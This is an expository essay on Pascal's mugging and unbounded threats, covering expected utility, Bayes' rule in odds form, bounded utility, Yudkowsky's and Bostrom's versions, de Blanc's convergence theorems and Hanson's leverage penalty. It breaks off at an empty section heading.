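# The claim to be the greatest threat one will ever face, and how to reason about threats that escalate without limit

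## What the claim says, and the tools for judging it

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. A stranger demands a small sum of money and threatens an enormous harm if the victim refuses. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the threatened harm is large enough, even a tiny probability multiplied by that harm may outweigh the loss of the money. The name is a play on Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that any chance of an infinite reward is worth a finite stake, though the mugging involves only finite amounts.

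Suppose he wants five dollars and tells her that a thousand people will die if she refuses. She doesn't believe him, so he raises the number to a million. She still doesn't believe him. He keeps raising it, then stops naming numbers and says, "This is the greatest threat you will ever face." He may add that nobody could conceive of a greater one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which gave the problem its name, describes a mugger who demands five dollars and threatens a specific number of victims, without ranking the threat against others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rewrote the story in *Pascal's mugging* (2009) as a dialogue about a promised reward. In his version, the mugger does rank the proposal, boasting that his final offer is "the best offer you are likely to see this year".

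### Size, rank and limit

By the end of such a conversation, the threatener has made three different claims that are easy to confuse. The size claim is that refusing will lead to a harm of a given magnitude, say a thousand deaths. The rank claim is that this threat is the greatest the victim will ever face. It is a forecast about her whole life, including the years in which he plays no part. Bostrom's mugger makes a more cautious version of it, which says "likely" and covers a year instead of a lifetime. The limit claim is that no greater threat is possible or conceivable, which has nothing to do with her life in particular.

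In this report, the "greatest" threat is the one whose threatener names the most harm, whether or not he could cause it. Threats could also be ranked by how dangerous they really are, taking their credibility into account, but then the claim to be the greatest would assume the mugger's honesty, which is in dispute.

On the adopted measure, a threat can be the greatest one ever hears and still be a bluff. If a woman hears only four threats in her life, and a schoolmate threatens to wreck her bicycle, a burglar to hurt her, an anonymous caller to blow up her office, and the mugger to kill a million people, the mugger's threat ranks highest even if he has no weapon, accomplices or plans. Conversely, a man may be able and willing to kill the thousand people he mentions, which makes his size claim true, but his rank claim is false if his listener later hears someone else threaten to kill ten thousand.

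The rank claim also doesn't require a greatest possible threat. Even someone who heard a new threat every second for a century would hear only about 3.2 billion of them, and any finite list of numbers has a largest member, or several tied for largest. Anyone who ever receives a threat will therefore receive a greatest one, whatever threats are possible. In the same way, the whole numbers written on a blackboard include a largest one, even though there is no largest whole number.

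The only inference that holds between the claims is from the limit claim to a weak form of the rank claim, in which ties count. If no greater threat is possible, the victim will never face a greater one. The limit claim does not imply the strict form ("greater than every other"), because a second stranger could name the same maximal harm next week. If the rank claim is read strictly, none of the three claims follows from another.

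The limit claim is also the hardest of the three to give a definite meaning. Its wording recalls Anselm of Canterbury, the medieval theologian who described God as that than which a greater cannot be conceived. Maitzen's *Anselmian Atheism* discusses Anselm's distinction between conceiving of the words that signify a thing and understanding what the thing is. Similarly, the mugger's victim can follow the sentence "no greater threat is conceivable" without having any particular harm in mind, and then she has no magnitude to calculate with.

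### Expected utility

Whether the five dollars are worth paying depends on how bad the harm would be and how probable it is. Expected utility theory is the standard way of combining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides the theory into a utility function, which assigns a real number to every outcome, a probability function, and a norm for combining the two. The norm is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome of an act by that outcome's probability, add up the products, and prefer the act with the highest total.

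The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, she gets 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, compared with 5 for taking it, so she should take it.

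If the utilities are instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes keep the same order. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice is reversed. To settle a choice, one therefore needs to know how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, explains these distances in terms of chances: an outcome of utility 6 is twice as important as one of utility 3 in the sense that a one-in-four chance of the first contributes as much as a one-in-two chance of the second. A threatener who tells his victim only that his threat comes top of her list has told her how it ranks, but not how much worse it is than the other threats.

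The same calculation applies to threats. Suppose a man threatens to break a window that costs 300 dollars to replace unless the victim pays him five dollars. We can treat a dollar as one unit of utility, which is a good enough approximation for small amounts. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that he will break the window if she refuses, and no chance if she pays, then refusing costs her an expected 30 dollars and paying costs her five. She should pay, at least if paying has no other consequences, such as his coming back tomorrow. The break-even point is a probability of 5/300, or one in sixty.

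That conclusion depends heavily on the words "never after a payment". The theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act, so the value of paying depends on how much it lowers the probability of the harm. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post made this point about the mugger, who might kill the people even if he gets his five dollars, or spare them even if he doesn't. If paying five dollars lowers the probability of a broken window only from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, it saves an expected three dollars, which is less than the payment.

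### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability that goes into the sum should move as the victim learns things. Bayes' rule tells her by how much, and for threats its most convenient form uses odds, which compare two hypotheses with each other. Odds of 1 to 1,000,000 that the mugger will do as he says mean that she thinks it a million times more probable that he will not. In the form given in the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule*, the posterior odds, those after the evidence, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

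posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Say the mugger points at a clock across the street and it stops. The victim thinks this is ten times as probable if he has magic powers and means to use them as it is if he is a fraud who got lucky. The likelihood ratio is 10, so her odds rise from 1:1,000,000 to 1:100,000. To turn odds into a probability, one divides the first term by the sum of both terms. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives the example of odds of 3:4, which make a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43. The victim's odds of 1:100,000 make a probability of 1 in 100,001, so she still thinks he is lying.

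Evidence that is equally probable on both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it may be. Evidence that is more probable if the speaker is a fraud has a ratio below 1. With the same prior odds, a ratio of one tenth would give posterior odds of 1 to 10,000,000.

What the mugger says is evidence too, and the victim can treat it the same way. For each sentence, she should ask how much more likely someone who will carry out such a threat is to say it than someone who will not. She should account for how alarming the sentence would be if true separately, in the utilities. In the discussion of *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, a contributor remarks that everyone could already assign some probability to his torturing an immense number of people, and asks whether that probability changes much once he makes "a bunch of cheap and familiar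 statements" about doing it. If honest threateners and frauds are equally likely to make those statements, the probability does not change.

Each time the mugger raises the number, he makes a new claim, and the victim cannot assume that her old odds still apply. Anyone who will kill at least a million people will kill at least a thousand, so the larger claim can never be more probable than the smaller one. The laws of probability do not determine how much less probable it is, and much of the later dispute is about that difference.

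Using both tools, and assuming that payment would certainly avert the harm, we can calculate how bad the harm must be to justify paying the mugger. At odds of 1 to 1,000,000 that his threat is real, paying five dollars makes sense only if the harm is worse than losing about five million dollars. After the trick with the clock, the threshold falls to about 500,000 dollars. The mugger can therefore get his victim to pay either by giving her evidence or by naming a greater harm, which takes him almost no effort.

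### Bounded and unbounded utility

Whether the threatener can always succeed by naming a greater harm depends on whether there is a limit to how bad things can be on the victim's scale of value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, define value as unbounded above when, for any finite payoff and any number *n*, another finite payoff is worth more than *n* times as much. They add that the same reasoning applies to outcomes worse than the starting point, which is the version needed for threats. Value has no lower bound if, for any finite harm and any *n*, another finite harm is more than *n* times as bad. It has a lower bound if, for some finite harm and some *n*, no finite harm is more than *n* times as bad.

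Three ways of scoring the badness of *N* deaths illustrate the definitions. The first counts every death in full, the second takes the square root of *N*, and the third uses 1,000 × *N* / (*N* + 1,000), chosen only because it levels off.

| Deaths | Every death in full | Square root | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | just under 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 32 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 999 |
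| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | just under 1,000 |

Utility is unbounded on the square-root scale. Each further death adds less than the one before, but the total still passes any given score if *N* is large enough. Goodsell makes the same observation about happy lives. If a hundred times as many lives were worth only ten times the utility, utility would still have no bound as long as the number of possible lives had none. The levelling-off scale is bounded. If the victim values her five dollars at one unit on that scale, paying can be worthwhile only if she puts the chance that the mugger is serious above one in a thousand, however many deaths he threatens.

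A bounded scale makes the limit claim true only if some outcome reaches the bound. On the levelling-off scale, a trillion deaths score a little under 1,000 and a trillion and one score very slightly more, so badness has a ceiling but there is no worst case. On all three scales, a mugger who names a finite number of deaths and says that no greater threat is possible is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether utility has limits. Goodsell counts Daniel Bernoulli, an eighteenth-century theorist of gambling, and the statistician Leonard Savage among those who put a finite upper limit on utility, but argues against one himself. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on the bad side, because each further year of a bad life does not seem any less bad than the one before.

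Goodsell distinguishes infinite from unbounded utility by the order of two choices. With an infinite harm, one chooses the outcome first, and any probability of it, however small, then outweighs a certain loss of one unit. With finite but unbounded harms, one chooses the probability first and then looks for an outcome bad enough to outweigh that loss. At a probability of one in a million, the outcome has to be worse than a million units, and at one in a trillion, worse than a trillion. Pascal's wager is about an infinite good. Bostrom's mugger, who describes his powers as "strictly finite", has to keep raising his figure to match his victim's doubts, which a threatener who began with an infinite harm would not need to do.

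### The two questions

When the mugger stops naming numbers and makes the rank claim instead ("this is the greatest threat you will ever face"), he raises a question about belief and a question about money. The question about belief is whether the claim changes the probability that the harm will happen if the victim refuses. In terms of odds, it is whether the claim has a likelihood ratio other than 1 once the victim has accounted for the size of the threat.

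The question about money is whether the claim changes what she should do with a limited sum. If she has only five dollars, she can hand it over only once, so what other people may demand of her later matters. Her answers to the two questions could well differ. A forecast about later threats might give her a reason to spend the money now, or to keep it, without changing the probability of this particular harm. And a change in that probability might be real but too small to affect what she ought to do.

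## 2007 to 2009: threats that grow faster than doubt

Pascal's mugging combines features of two much older problems. In Pascal's wager, the stake is so large that the listener's doubts stop mattering. In the St Petersburg game, every prize is finite, but the prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink.

### Pascal's wager

Pascal did not try to prove that God exists. In the notes that became his *Pensées*, he argued that believing is the better bet, with an infinitely happy life as the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* writes *p* for the probability that God exists and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ for the three finite outcomes, which gives:

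expected utility of wagering for God = ∞ × *p* + *f*₁ × (1 − *p*) = ∞

expected utility of wagering against God = *f*₂ × *p* + *f*₃ × (1 − *p*), a finite number

The size of *p* makes no difference unless it is exactly zero.

The best-known reply to Pascal's wager is the many-gods objection. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could make the same argument, and so can any religion that promises an infinite reward. James Cargile showed in 1966 how easy it is to invent more candidates. For each real number *x*, we can imagine a god who likes contemplating *x* more than anything else. There might even be a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* credits to Michael Martin.

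The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek found a further difficulty. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss is worth as much as the wager. Going out for a hamburger is worth just as much if there is some chance that the diner will end up believing in God anyway. Every act has the same infinite value, so the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another.

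### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version of the game, played with a die, in a letter of 9 September 1713, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* works out the expected winnings:

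½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each possible outcome adds one dollar, and there is no last outcome, so the sum is infinite. By this reckoning, the player should pay any price to play, although she will win at most four dollars three times out of four.

Cramer suggested that a sensible person values money less the more of it there is. If the value of a sum of money is its square root, his version of the game is worth only about 2.9 coins. But Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the paradox back. If a player's utility is the square root of her winnings, a prize of 4ⁿ dollars instead of 2ⁿ has a utility of 2ⁿ, and her expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 and so on.

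Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected that anyone who offers this game is a liar, since no bank could cover every prize. Hájek and Michael Smithson answered that this doesn't help a listener who thinks there is any chance the offer is genuine, because any positive probability of playing a game with infinite expected utility has infinite expected utility too. The game is already close to a mugging, since the player thinks the person making the offer is almost certainly lying, but should still pay him if she goes by expected utility.

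The mugging still differs from the St Petersburg game, where the coin fixes the probabilities and everyone knows them. A mugger's victim has to estimate the probabilities herself, so whether the threatened harms grow faster than her doubts depends on the rule she uses to assign priors.

### Solomonoff induction and very large numbers

On 19 October 2007, Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, published a post about one such rule, Solomonoff induction. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. It treats each hypothesis about the world as a computer program that generates what one observes. The prior probability of a hypothesis is 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Every extra bit halves the prior, so a 10-bit hypothesis gets about one in a thousand and a 20-bit hypothesis about one in a million. The rule is a precise version of Occam's razor, the old advice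 to prefer simple explanations.

The rule does not depend on how long the program runs or how much memory it needs. A short program can therefore describe an enormous world, and the world's size does not lower its probability.

For most numbers this does no harm. A typical hundred-digit number has no description much shorter than its own digits, which take about 332 bits, so a hypothesis that singles it out has a prior of roughly one in 10^100. If a mugger threatened that many deaths, the victim's doubt would be about as large as the number. But some numbers have descriptions far shorter than themselves. Yudkowsky takes his from the up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each additional arrow repeats the operation before it:

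| Expression | How to read it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3^3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3^^3 | 3^(3^3), a tower of three threes | 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 3^^^3 | 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes | far too long to write out |
| 3^^^^3 | 3^^^(3^^^3) | see below |

A tower of just four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the known universe, which Yudkowsky puts at 10^80, has 81. 3^^^^3 appears in a list that starts with 3 and in which each later entry is a tower of threes as tall as the entry before it. The second entry is 7,625,597,484,987, the third is 3^^^3, and 3^^^^3 is the entry in position 3^^^3.

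Suppose that each additional arrow adds eight bits to the description of the threat. If a mugger raises his threat from 3^3 deaths to 3^^3, his claim becomes 256 times less probable, but the harm becomes 282,429,536,481 times greater, so the expected number of deaths rises about 1.1 billion times. The next arrow makes the claim another 256 times less probable and multiplies the deaths by a number too large for anyone to write out in full.

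### Yudkowsky's mugger

The mugger in the post claims to have "magic powers from outside the Matrix" and threatens to use them to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars. Yudkowsky admits that this claim is much less simple than it sounds. A program for it has to describe a world that someone is simulating from outside, on a machine that can run computations of any finite size, and a visitor in that world who is in touch with the machine's operator. The claim's prior probability is therefore far smaller than one would guess from the short English phrase.

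The prior is still nowhere near small enough to offset the mugger's number. If the description takes a billion bits, the prior is about one in 10^301,000,000, a decimal that begins with some 300 million zeros. Multiplying a tower of four threes by this fraction leaves a number that still has about 3.6 trillion digits, and the mugger's number is incomparably larger than that tower. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a decimal whose string of zeros is as long as the Bible.

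The many-gods objection is much weaker when the stakes are finite. Yudkowsky thinks it defeats the original wager easily enough, because all the infinities are the same size and one can argue that they cancel. Equal finite rewards cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. For example, two gods might each offer a reward of 10^100 to their own followers and nothing to the other's. If the first exists with probability 10^−6 and the second's probability is lower by 10^−12, following the first instead of the second raises the expected reward by 10^−12 × 10^100, or 10^88. With larger rewards, an even smaller difference in probability would produce the same advantage.

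Several commenters on the post nonetheless thought that the possibilities would cancel out. They argued that the mugger might kill everyone because he got the money. Typing QWERTYUIOP might, for all anyone knows, kill just as many people in the world outside, or save them, and nobody avoids typing it for that reason. Yudkowsky answered that these are different hypotheses with different programs, so an AI that really computed their priors would have no reason to find them equal. He added that it doesn't matter which way the difference goes: "Let the differential be negative. Same problem." If paying turned out to be the more dangerous act, the AI would keep its five dollars even if that meant sacrificing the Earth.

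That seems right about exact cancellation, but it doesn't settle whether paying would help, and the commenters disagreed about this too. One thought that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replied that this mugger either isn't an ordinary person, so the generalization may not apply to him, or has opened with an outrageous lie for profit. The example therefore establishes that, under this prior, a literal calculator's choice would depend on guesses about wizards and not on knowledge about the world. It doesn't establish that the calculator would pay.

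Another group of objections concerned the value of the lives. The badness of deaths might level off as their number grows, or, as Michael Vassar suggested, any number of identical lives might count as one. Human beings can differ in only so many ways, so on his view 3^^^^3 people could never count in full. A commenter replied that the mugger could threaten 3^^^^3 units of disutility, on whatever scale the victim uses, without specifying the harm. Menger adjusted the St Petersburg prizes in the same way, and the method works unless the scale has a limit.

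Another commenter proposed that threats lose credibility as they grow. A threat to kill ten people would worry him very slightly less than a threat to kill one, a threat to kill a thousand roughly ten times less, and a threat to kill a million not at all. Yudkowsky objected that nature follows no such rule. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they could not skip the calculation by assuming that so many deaths must be improbable. His example works well for physical hazards but is less convincing for threats, because the person making a threat picks the number and may pick it for its effect.

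Yudkowsky posed this as a problem about AI. A person laughs off the threat and plans for the likely case, in which the mugger is "just a philosopher out for a fast buck". But a program that estimates probabilities by a limited version of Solomonoff induction follows only its code, which has no instruction to dismiss the threat. Even if someone made the threat as a joke, the tiny chance of 3^^^^3 deaths could override everything else in the program's calculations.

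He offered no solution. He wondered whether he was silently dropping small probabilities, or resisting any argument that "anyone could make". He considered treating hypotheses as less probable if they need a great deal of computing time or memory. This would remove the problem, but he doubted that such hypotheses really are less likely to be true. The same penalty would favour the view that the galaxies are little lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes much less computation. He was sure only that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than pay.

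### Bostrom's escalating offer

Yudkowsky's mugger states a single number, while the mugger in Bostrom's 2009 dialogue raises his number after failed attempts. Those failures make it easier to see why his last attempt succeeds.

The mugger demands Pascal's wallet in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun. He promises instead that if Pascal hands over the wallet now, he will come to Pascal's house tomorrow with twice what was in it. When Pascal refuses, the mugger offers ten times as much. He then asks how likely Pascal thinks he is to keep his promise, and Pascal says one in a thousand. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents of the wallet.

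The wallet holds 10 livres, so the mugger is promising 20,000. At a probability of one in a thousand, that promise would be worth 20 livres, twice what the wallet holds. But Pascal refuses again, because he gave that estimate for a promise of 100 livres. He thinks a payment of 20,000 is much less likely, and he doubts that the mugger even has that much money. The deal is a bad one if the probability is below one in 2,000.

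The mugger then says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal has already agreed that his utility is unbounded, that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and that he is not risk-averse and does not discount the future. Pascal gives a probability of one in a quadrillion that the mugger has these powers, and one in 10 quadrillion that he both has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant.

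From there it is arithmetic. Pascal's 10 livres are worth one happy day to him, which he and the mugger call one unit. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair deal at Pascal's odds, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99

| Promise | Pascal's probability | Expected return | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 livres | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 livres | 10 livres |
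| 20,000 livres | "much lower" | less than 20 livres | 10 livres |
| 10 quadrillion happy days | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 day | 1 day |
| 1,000 quadrillion happy days | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 100 days | 1 day |

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. He will almost certainly get nothing in return, but he has a minute chance of a happy life about 200,000 times as long as the age of the universe.

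The mugger wins because the two bottom rows of the table have the same probability. When the mugger raises his offer from 100 livres to 20,000, Pascal lowers the odds. In the second half of the conversation, Pascal commits to a single probability for every possible promise before hearing the mugger's. The mugger then only has to divide 100 by that probability to set his offer. If Pascal had said one in 10^30, the offer would have been 10^32 days.

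Pascal could have refused the mugger by insisting on a separate probability for each promise. To refuse 1,000 quadrillion days, he would have needed to put the chance of getting them below one in 1,000 quadrillion, a hundred times lower than the figure he gave. To refuse every possible promise, he would have needed to give a promise of *N* days a probability below 1/*N*, for every *N*.

It isn't obvious that he is entitled to do so. He has a respectable reason for using a single figure. If the man really is a magician from the Seventh Dimension, it is no great stretch to suppose that he can do what he says, and the hypothesis that someone has unlimited finite powers doesn't become less probable each time the man mentions a larger number. Pascal could reply that someone with limited powers is more likely than someone with unlimited ones, or that a magician might have the power and still lie.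 These considerations lower the probability of large payments, but may not lower it in proportion to their size. If the probability falls more slowly than the payment grows, the mugger can still find a payment large enough for his offer to work.

The dialogue would be about a threat if the mugger instead promised Pascal the same number of miserable days for refusing. Pascal would then expect to lose 100 units by refusing and one by paying. The mugger's boast that Pascal is unlikely to see a better offer this year comes after they have finished the calculation, so it doesn't affect the surplus of 99 units.

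### De Blanc's function

Yudkowsky had discussed a version of his problem in the summer of 2006 with Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, and others. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc proved that the problem extends well beyond any particular mugger. His result applies to agents who consider every computable hypothesis about the world. A function is computable if some program can calculate its value for any input in a finite time.

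In his model, an act is a whole number *k*, and the environment responds with another whole number. The agent has tried a finite number of acts and seen the responses. Her hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with those observations, and she gives each a positive probability. She also has a utility for each possible response. The expected utility of a new act *k* is a sum with one term for each hypothesis.

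De Blanc makes two further assumptions. The first limits how fast the probabilities can shrink. If all possible programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, some computable function must give each program a positive number no greater than the probability of the corresponding hypothesis. This function could be 2^−n for program number *n*, or it could shrink far more steeply. The second assumption is that utility is unbounded, and that its absolute value is always at least as large as some unbounded computable function. Since only absolute values matter, the utilities can be rewards, harms or a mixture.

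The proof starts with a function B, where B(*x*) is the largest answer that any of the programs 0 to *x* gives on the input *k*. If the first five programs give 7, no answer, 3, 1,000 and 12, then B(0), B(1) and B(2) are 7, and B(3) and B(4) are 1,000. No program can compute B, because no general method can tell which programs will never give an answer and which are just slow.

B also outgrows every computable function, meaning that it exceeds each one infinitely often. Suppose instead that B exceeded some computable function *f* only finitely many times. Adding a large enough constant to *f* would then give another computable function, F, that is always greater than B. By a standard result called the recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in the list, so some program, number *m*, responds to every input with F(*m*). B(*m*) is the largest response among programs 0 to *m*, so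 it is at least F(*m*). This contradicts F being always greater than B.

### From large numbers to large utilities

De Blanc next turns these large numbers into hypotheses about the world. For each *j*, he builds a new program around the one that produced B(*j*). The new program gives the known response to every act the agent has already tried. For any other act, it searches for a response whose utility is at least B(*j*) in absolute value, and it will find one because utility is unbounded. The agent has seen nothing that contradicts this hypothesis, so she has to consider it.

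The last step compares the utilities with the probabilities. The construction is mechanical, so there is a computable function *q* such that the hypothesis built for *j* has a probability of at least 1/*q*(*j*). Because *q* is computable, B(*j*) is at least as large as *q*(*j*) for infinitely many values of *j*. In each of those cases:

size of the utility ≥ B(*j*) ≥ *q*(*j*) ≥ 1 / probability

The utility multiplied by the probability is therefore at least 1 or at most −1. The expected utility of the act is a sum of infinitely many such terms, so it can't converge. The same happens in the St Petersburg game, where each outcome adds exactly 1, except that here no one has designed the prizes. If utility is bounded, the sum always converges. De Blanc concludes that, for an agent with such a prior, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

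In Yudkowsky's example, a short phrase names a harm large enough to overwhelm a Solomonoff prior. De Blanc's proof covers every prior that satisfies his assumption, so making complicated hypotheses even less probable does not help. Cutting the weight of program number *n* from 2^−n to one divided by a tower of *n* threes still leaves a computable function of *n*, so B still exceeds the weight's reciprocal infinitely often.

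### A lifetime of choices

In the first paper, the agent considers a single act. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent who acts repeatedly. In each round she acts and receives a perception from the environment. A policy specifies her action after every possible history, and her utility depends on the endless sequence of perceptions.

The second paper considers unlimited good and unlimited harm separately. If utility is unbounded above, in a way that a program can verify from the beginnings of perception sequences, the expected utility of every policy is plus infinity or undefined. If utility is unbounded below in the same way, the case that matters for threats, the expected utility of every policy is minus infinity or undefined. If it is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is always undefined.

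Experience doesn't help, because the environments in the proof predict everything the agent has seen so far with certainty. By Bayes' rule, evidence that a hypothesis predicted with certainty can never lower its probability. However long the agent lives, infinitely many of these environments will remain.

### Mugging without a mugger

In de Blanc's models, expected utility fails to converge even though nobody makes a threat. The act *k* can be anything the agent hasn't tried before, and what might follow from it is enough to keep its expected utility from converging. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had noticed something similar when he wrote that "you can pascal-mug yourself". To do so, a person only has to wonder whether the lives of 3^^^^3 people depend on what they do next.

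*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue modelled on Bostrom's, makes the point with a mugger who claims no special powers. He tries to get a pint from a descendant of Pascal in a pub by appealing to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect the long-term future of humanity.

The mugger's escalation is therefore unnecessary against a victim who meets de Blanc's assumptions. Even before the mugger speaks, neither paying nor refusing has a finite expected utility, so the victim can't use expected utility to choose between them. Naming a larger number doesn't change this, and neither does announcing that no greater threat will ever come. The victim is in a similar position to the diner in the objection to Pascal's wager, for whom the hamburger was worth as much as salvation.

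Comparing policies only by the differences between their outcomes does not solve the problem. The philosopher Mark Colyvan has proposed a rule for the St Petersburg game that compares two options outcome by outcome and adds up the differences. The environments in the 2009 proof produce the same perceptions whatever the agent does, so they give her no reason to prefer one policy to another. But a small change to de Blanc's construction defeats the rule. For every environment that delivers a vast harm regardless, there is another that delivers it only if the agent refuses to pay, and a third that delivers it only if she pays. Adding the condition takes only a few extra lines of program, so a computable function also bounds these environments' probabilities from below. The differences between paying and refusing then include infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so their sum doesn't converge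 either.

### The exits

De Blanc concludes that an agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies if her utility function is unbounded, computable and dependent only on her perceptions, and her prior resembles Solomonoff's. He does not claim to have shown that utility must be bounded, and he lists four things she could change.

She could care about something other than her own perceptions. De Blanc assumes she doesn't, and calls this the most questionable of his assumptions, since it is like supposing that people care about how their families appear to them and not about the families themselves. Without it, his theorem no longer applies, but the sums still might not converge. Whether they do depends on the utility function, and de Blanc thinks the argument might extend to some other utility functions.

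An agent could have a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example is an agent who values a sequence of perceptions by its complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Complexity has no upper limit, but a program can't produce a sequence much more complex than itself. If the prior gives program number *n* a weight of 2^−n, program number 1,000 has a weight of less than one in 10^300, and its sequence has a utility of about 10 bits plus a constant. Weight times utility shrinks so quickly as *n* grows that the expected utility is finite. The example proves that unbounded utility and finite expectations can coexist, but hardly anyone values only complexity, and it offers little to a person who counts deaths.

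She could rule out some computable environments altogether, much as a strict atheist escapes Pascal's wager by giving God a probability of zero. But then no evidence could change her mind about the environments she has excluded, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio leaves them at zero. If the mugger rearranged the stars on request, she would still have to deny that he had the powers he claimed.

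The simplest change, in de Blanc's opinion, is to put a bound on utility, which guarantees that the sums converge.

His assumptions also leave room for a prior that shrinks in proportion as the stakes grow, a possibility he does not list. The proof requires that a program be able to compute a lower limit on each probability from the hypothesis's position in the list, without knowing how much is at stake if the hypothesis is true. A prior that depends on the stakes in this way has no such limit, so the proof does not apply to it. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a penalty of roughly this kind in reply to Yudkowsky's post.

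## 2007 to 2013: making larger threats less probable in advance

Bostrom's Pascal could have kept his wallet if, before anyone made him an offer, he had adopted a rule that lowers a claim's probability at least as fast as its size rises. He could easily invent such a rule, but it would be harder to find one he had reason to believe.

### Hanson's counting argument

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post wanted to assign a low prior to states of the world in which many people get hurt. In a comment on 21 October 2007, Hanson mentioned that idea and looked for a more promising one. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) sets out the reasoning in detail. Hanson agreed that Yudkowsky had understood him, but said he didn't think he had considered the matter much at the time.

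The argument is about the victim's position, not the size of the world. A universe with a vast number of people may be quite probable, but very few of those people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should suspect that she isn't.

Suppose that *M* people exist, that at most ten occasions settle each person's fate, and that at most ten people share the responsibility on each occasion. At most 100 people then decide any one person's fate. If we list every pair of a person and someone who decides her fate, the list has at most 100 × *M* entries. Anyone who decides the fate of *N* people appears as the decider in *N* entries, so there can be at most 100 × *M* / *N* such deciders, or 100/*N* of the population. Among a billion people, for example, at most 100,000 could each decide the fate of a million.

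Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty, to distinguish it from the complexity penalty in Solomonoff induction. The two tens are arbitrary, and what matters is that the prior falls in proportion to *N*. Say the victim gives one chance in a billion to the mugger's having magic powers and meaning what he says, before she considers how many people he threatens. The penalty, simplified to 1/*N*, then has the following effect:

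| Deaths threatened | Expected deaths without the penalty | Probability with the penalty | Expected deaths with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one millionth | 1 in 10^12 | one billionth |
| 1,000,000 | one thousandth | 1 in 10^15 | one billionth |
| 10^100 | 10^91 | 1 in 10^109 | one billionth |

The *N* in the harm cancels the *N* in the probability, so the mugger gains nothing by escalating. The victim should pay five dollars only if she values a life at more than five billion dollars. Convincing her that his threat is the greatest she will ever face wouldn't help him either, because threats of every size carry the same weight when the evidence for them is equally good. If the prior fell only as one over the square root of *N*, a threat to kill a million times as many people would still carry a thousand times the weight.

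The requirement that probabilities add up to one does not remove the need for a special penalty on larger threats. It does rule out a prior of at least 1/*N* for every number of deaths *N* from some point on, because the total would be infinite. But this restricts only typical numbers, and a mugger will naturally choose exceptions, such as towers of threes. A prior could give probability ½ to a single three, ¼ to a tower of two threes, ⅛ to a tower of three threes and so on, and nothing to any other number. These probabilities add up to one, but the expected deaths grow without limit from one tower to the next.

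The leverage penalty is also consistent with Yudkowsky's example of the atomic bomb, which counted against a flat rule that large disasters are improbable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in the 1940s, so the penalty gives anyone at most one chance in 23 million of being in the position of the physicists who had to check whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. About 25 bits of evidence are enough to overcome those odds, and the physicists had far more just from looking around the laboratory.

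### Adding complexity back in

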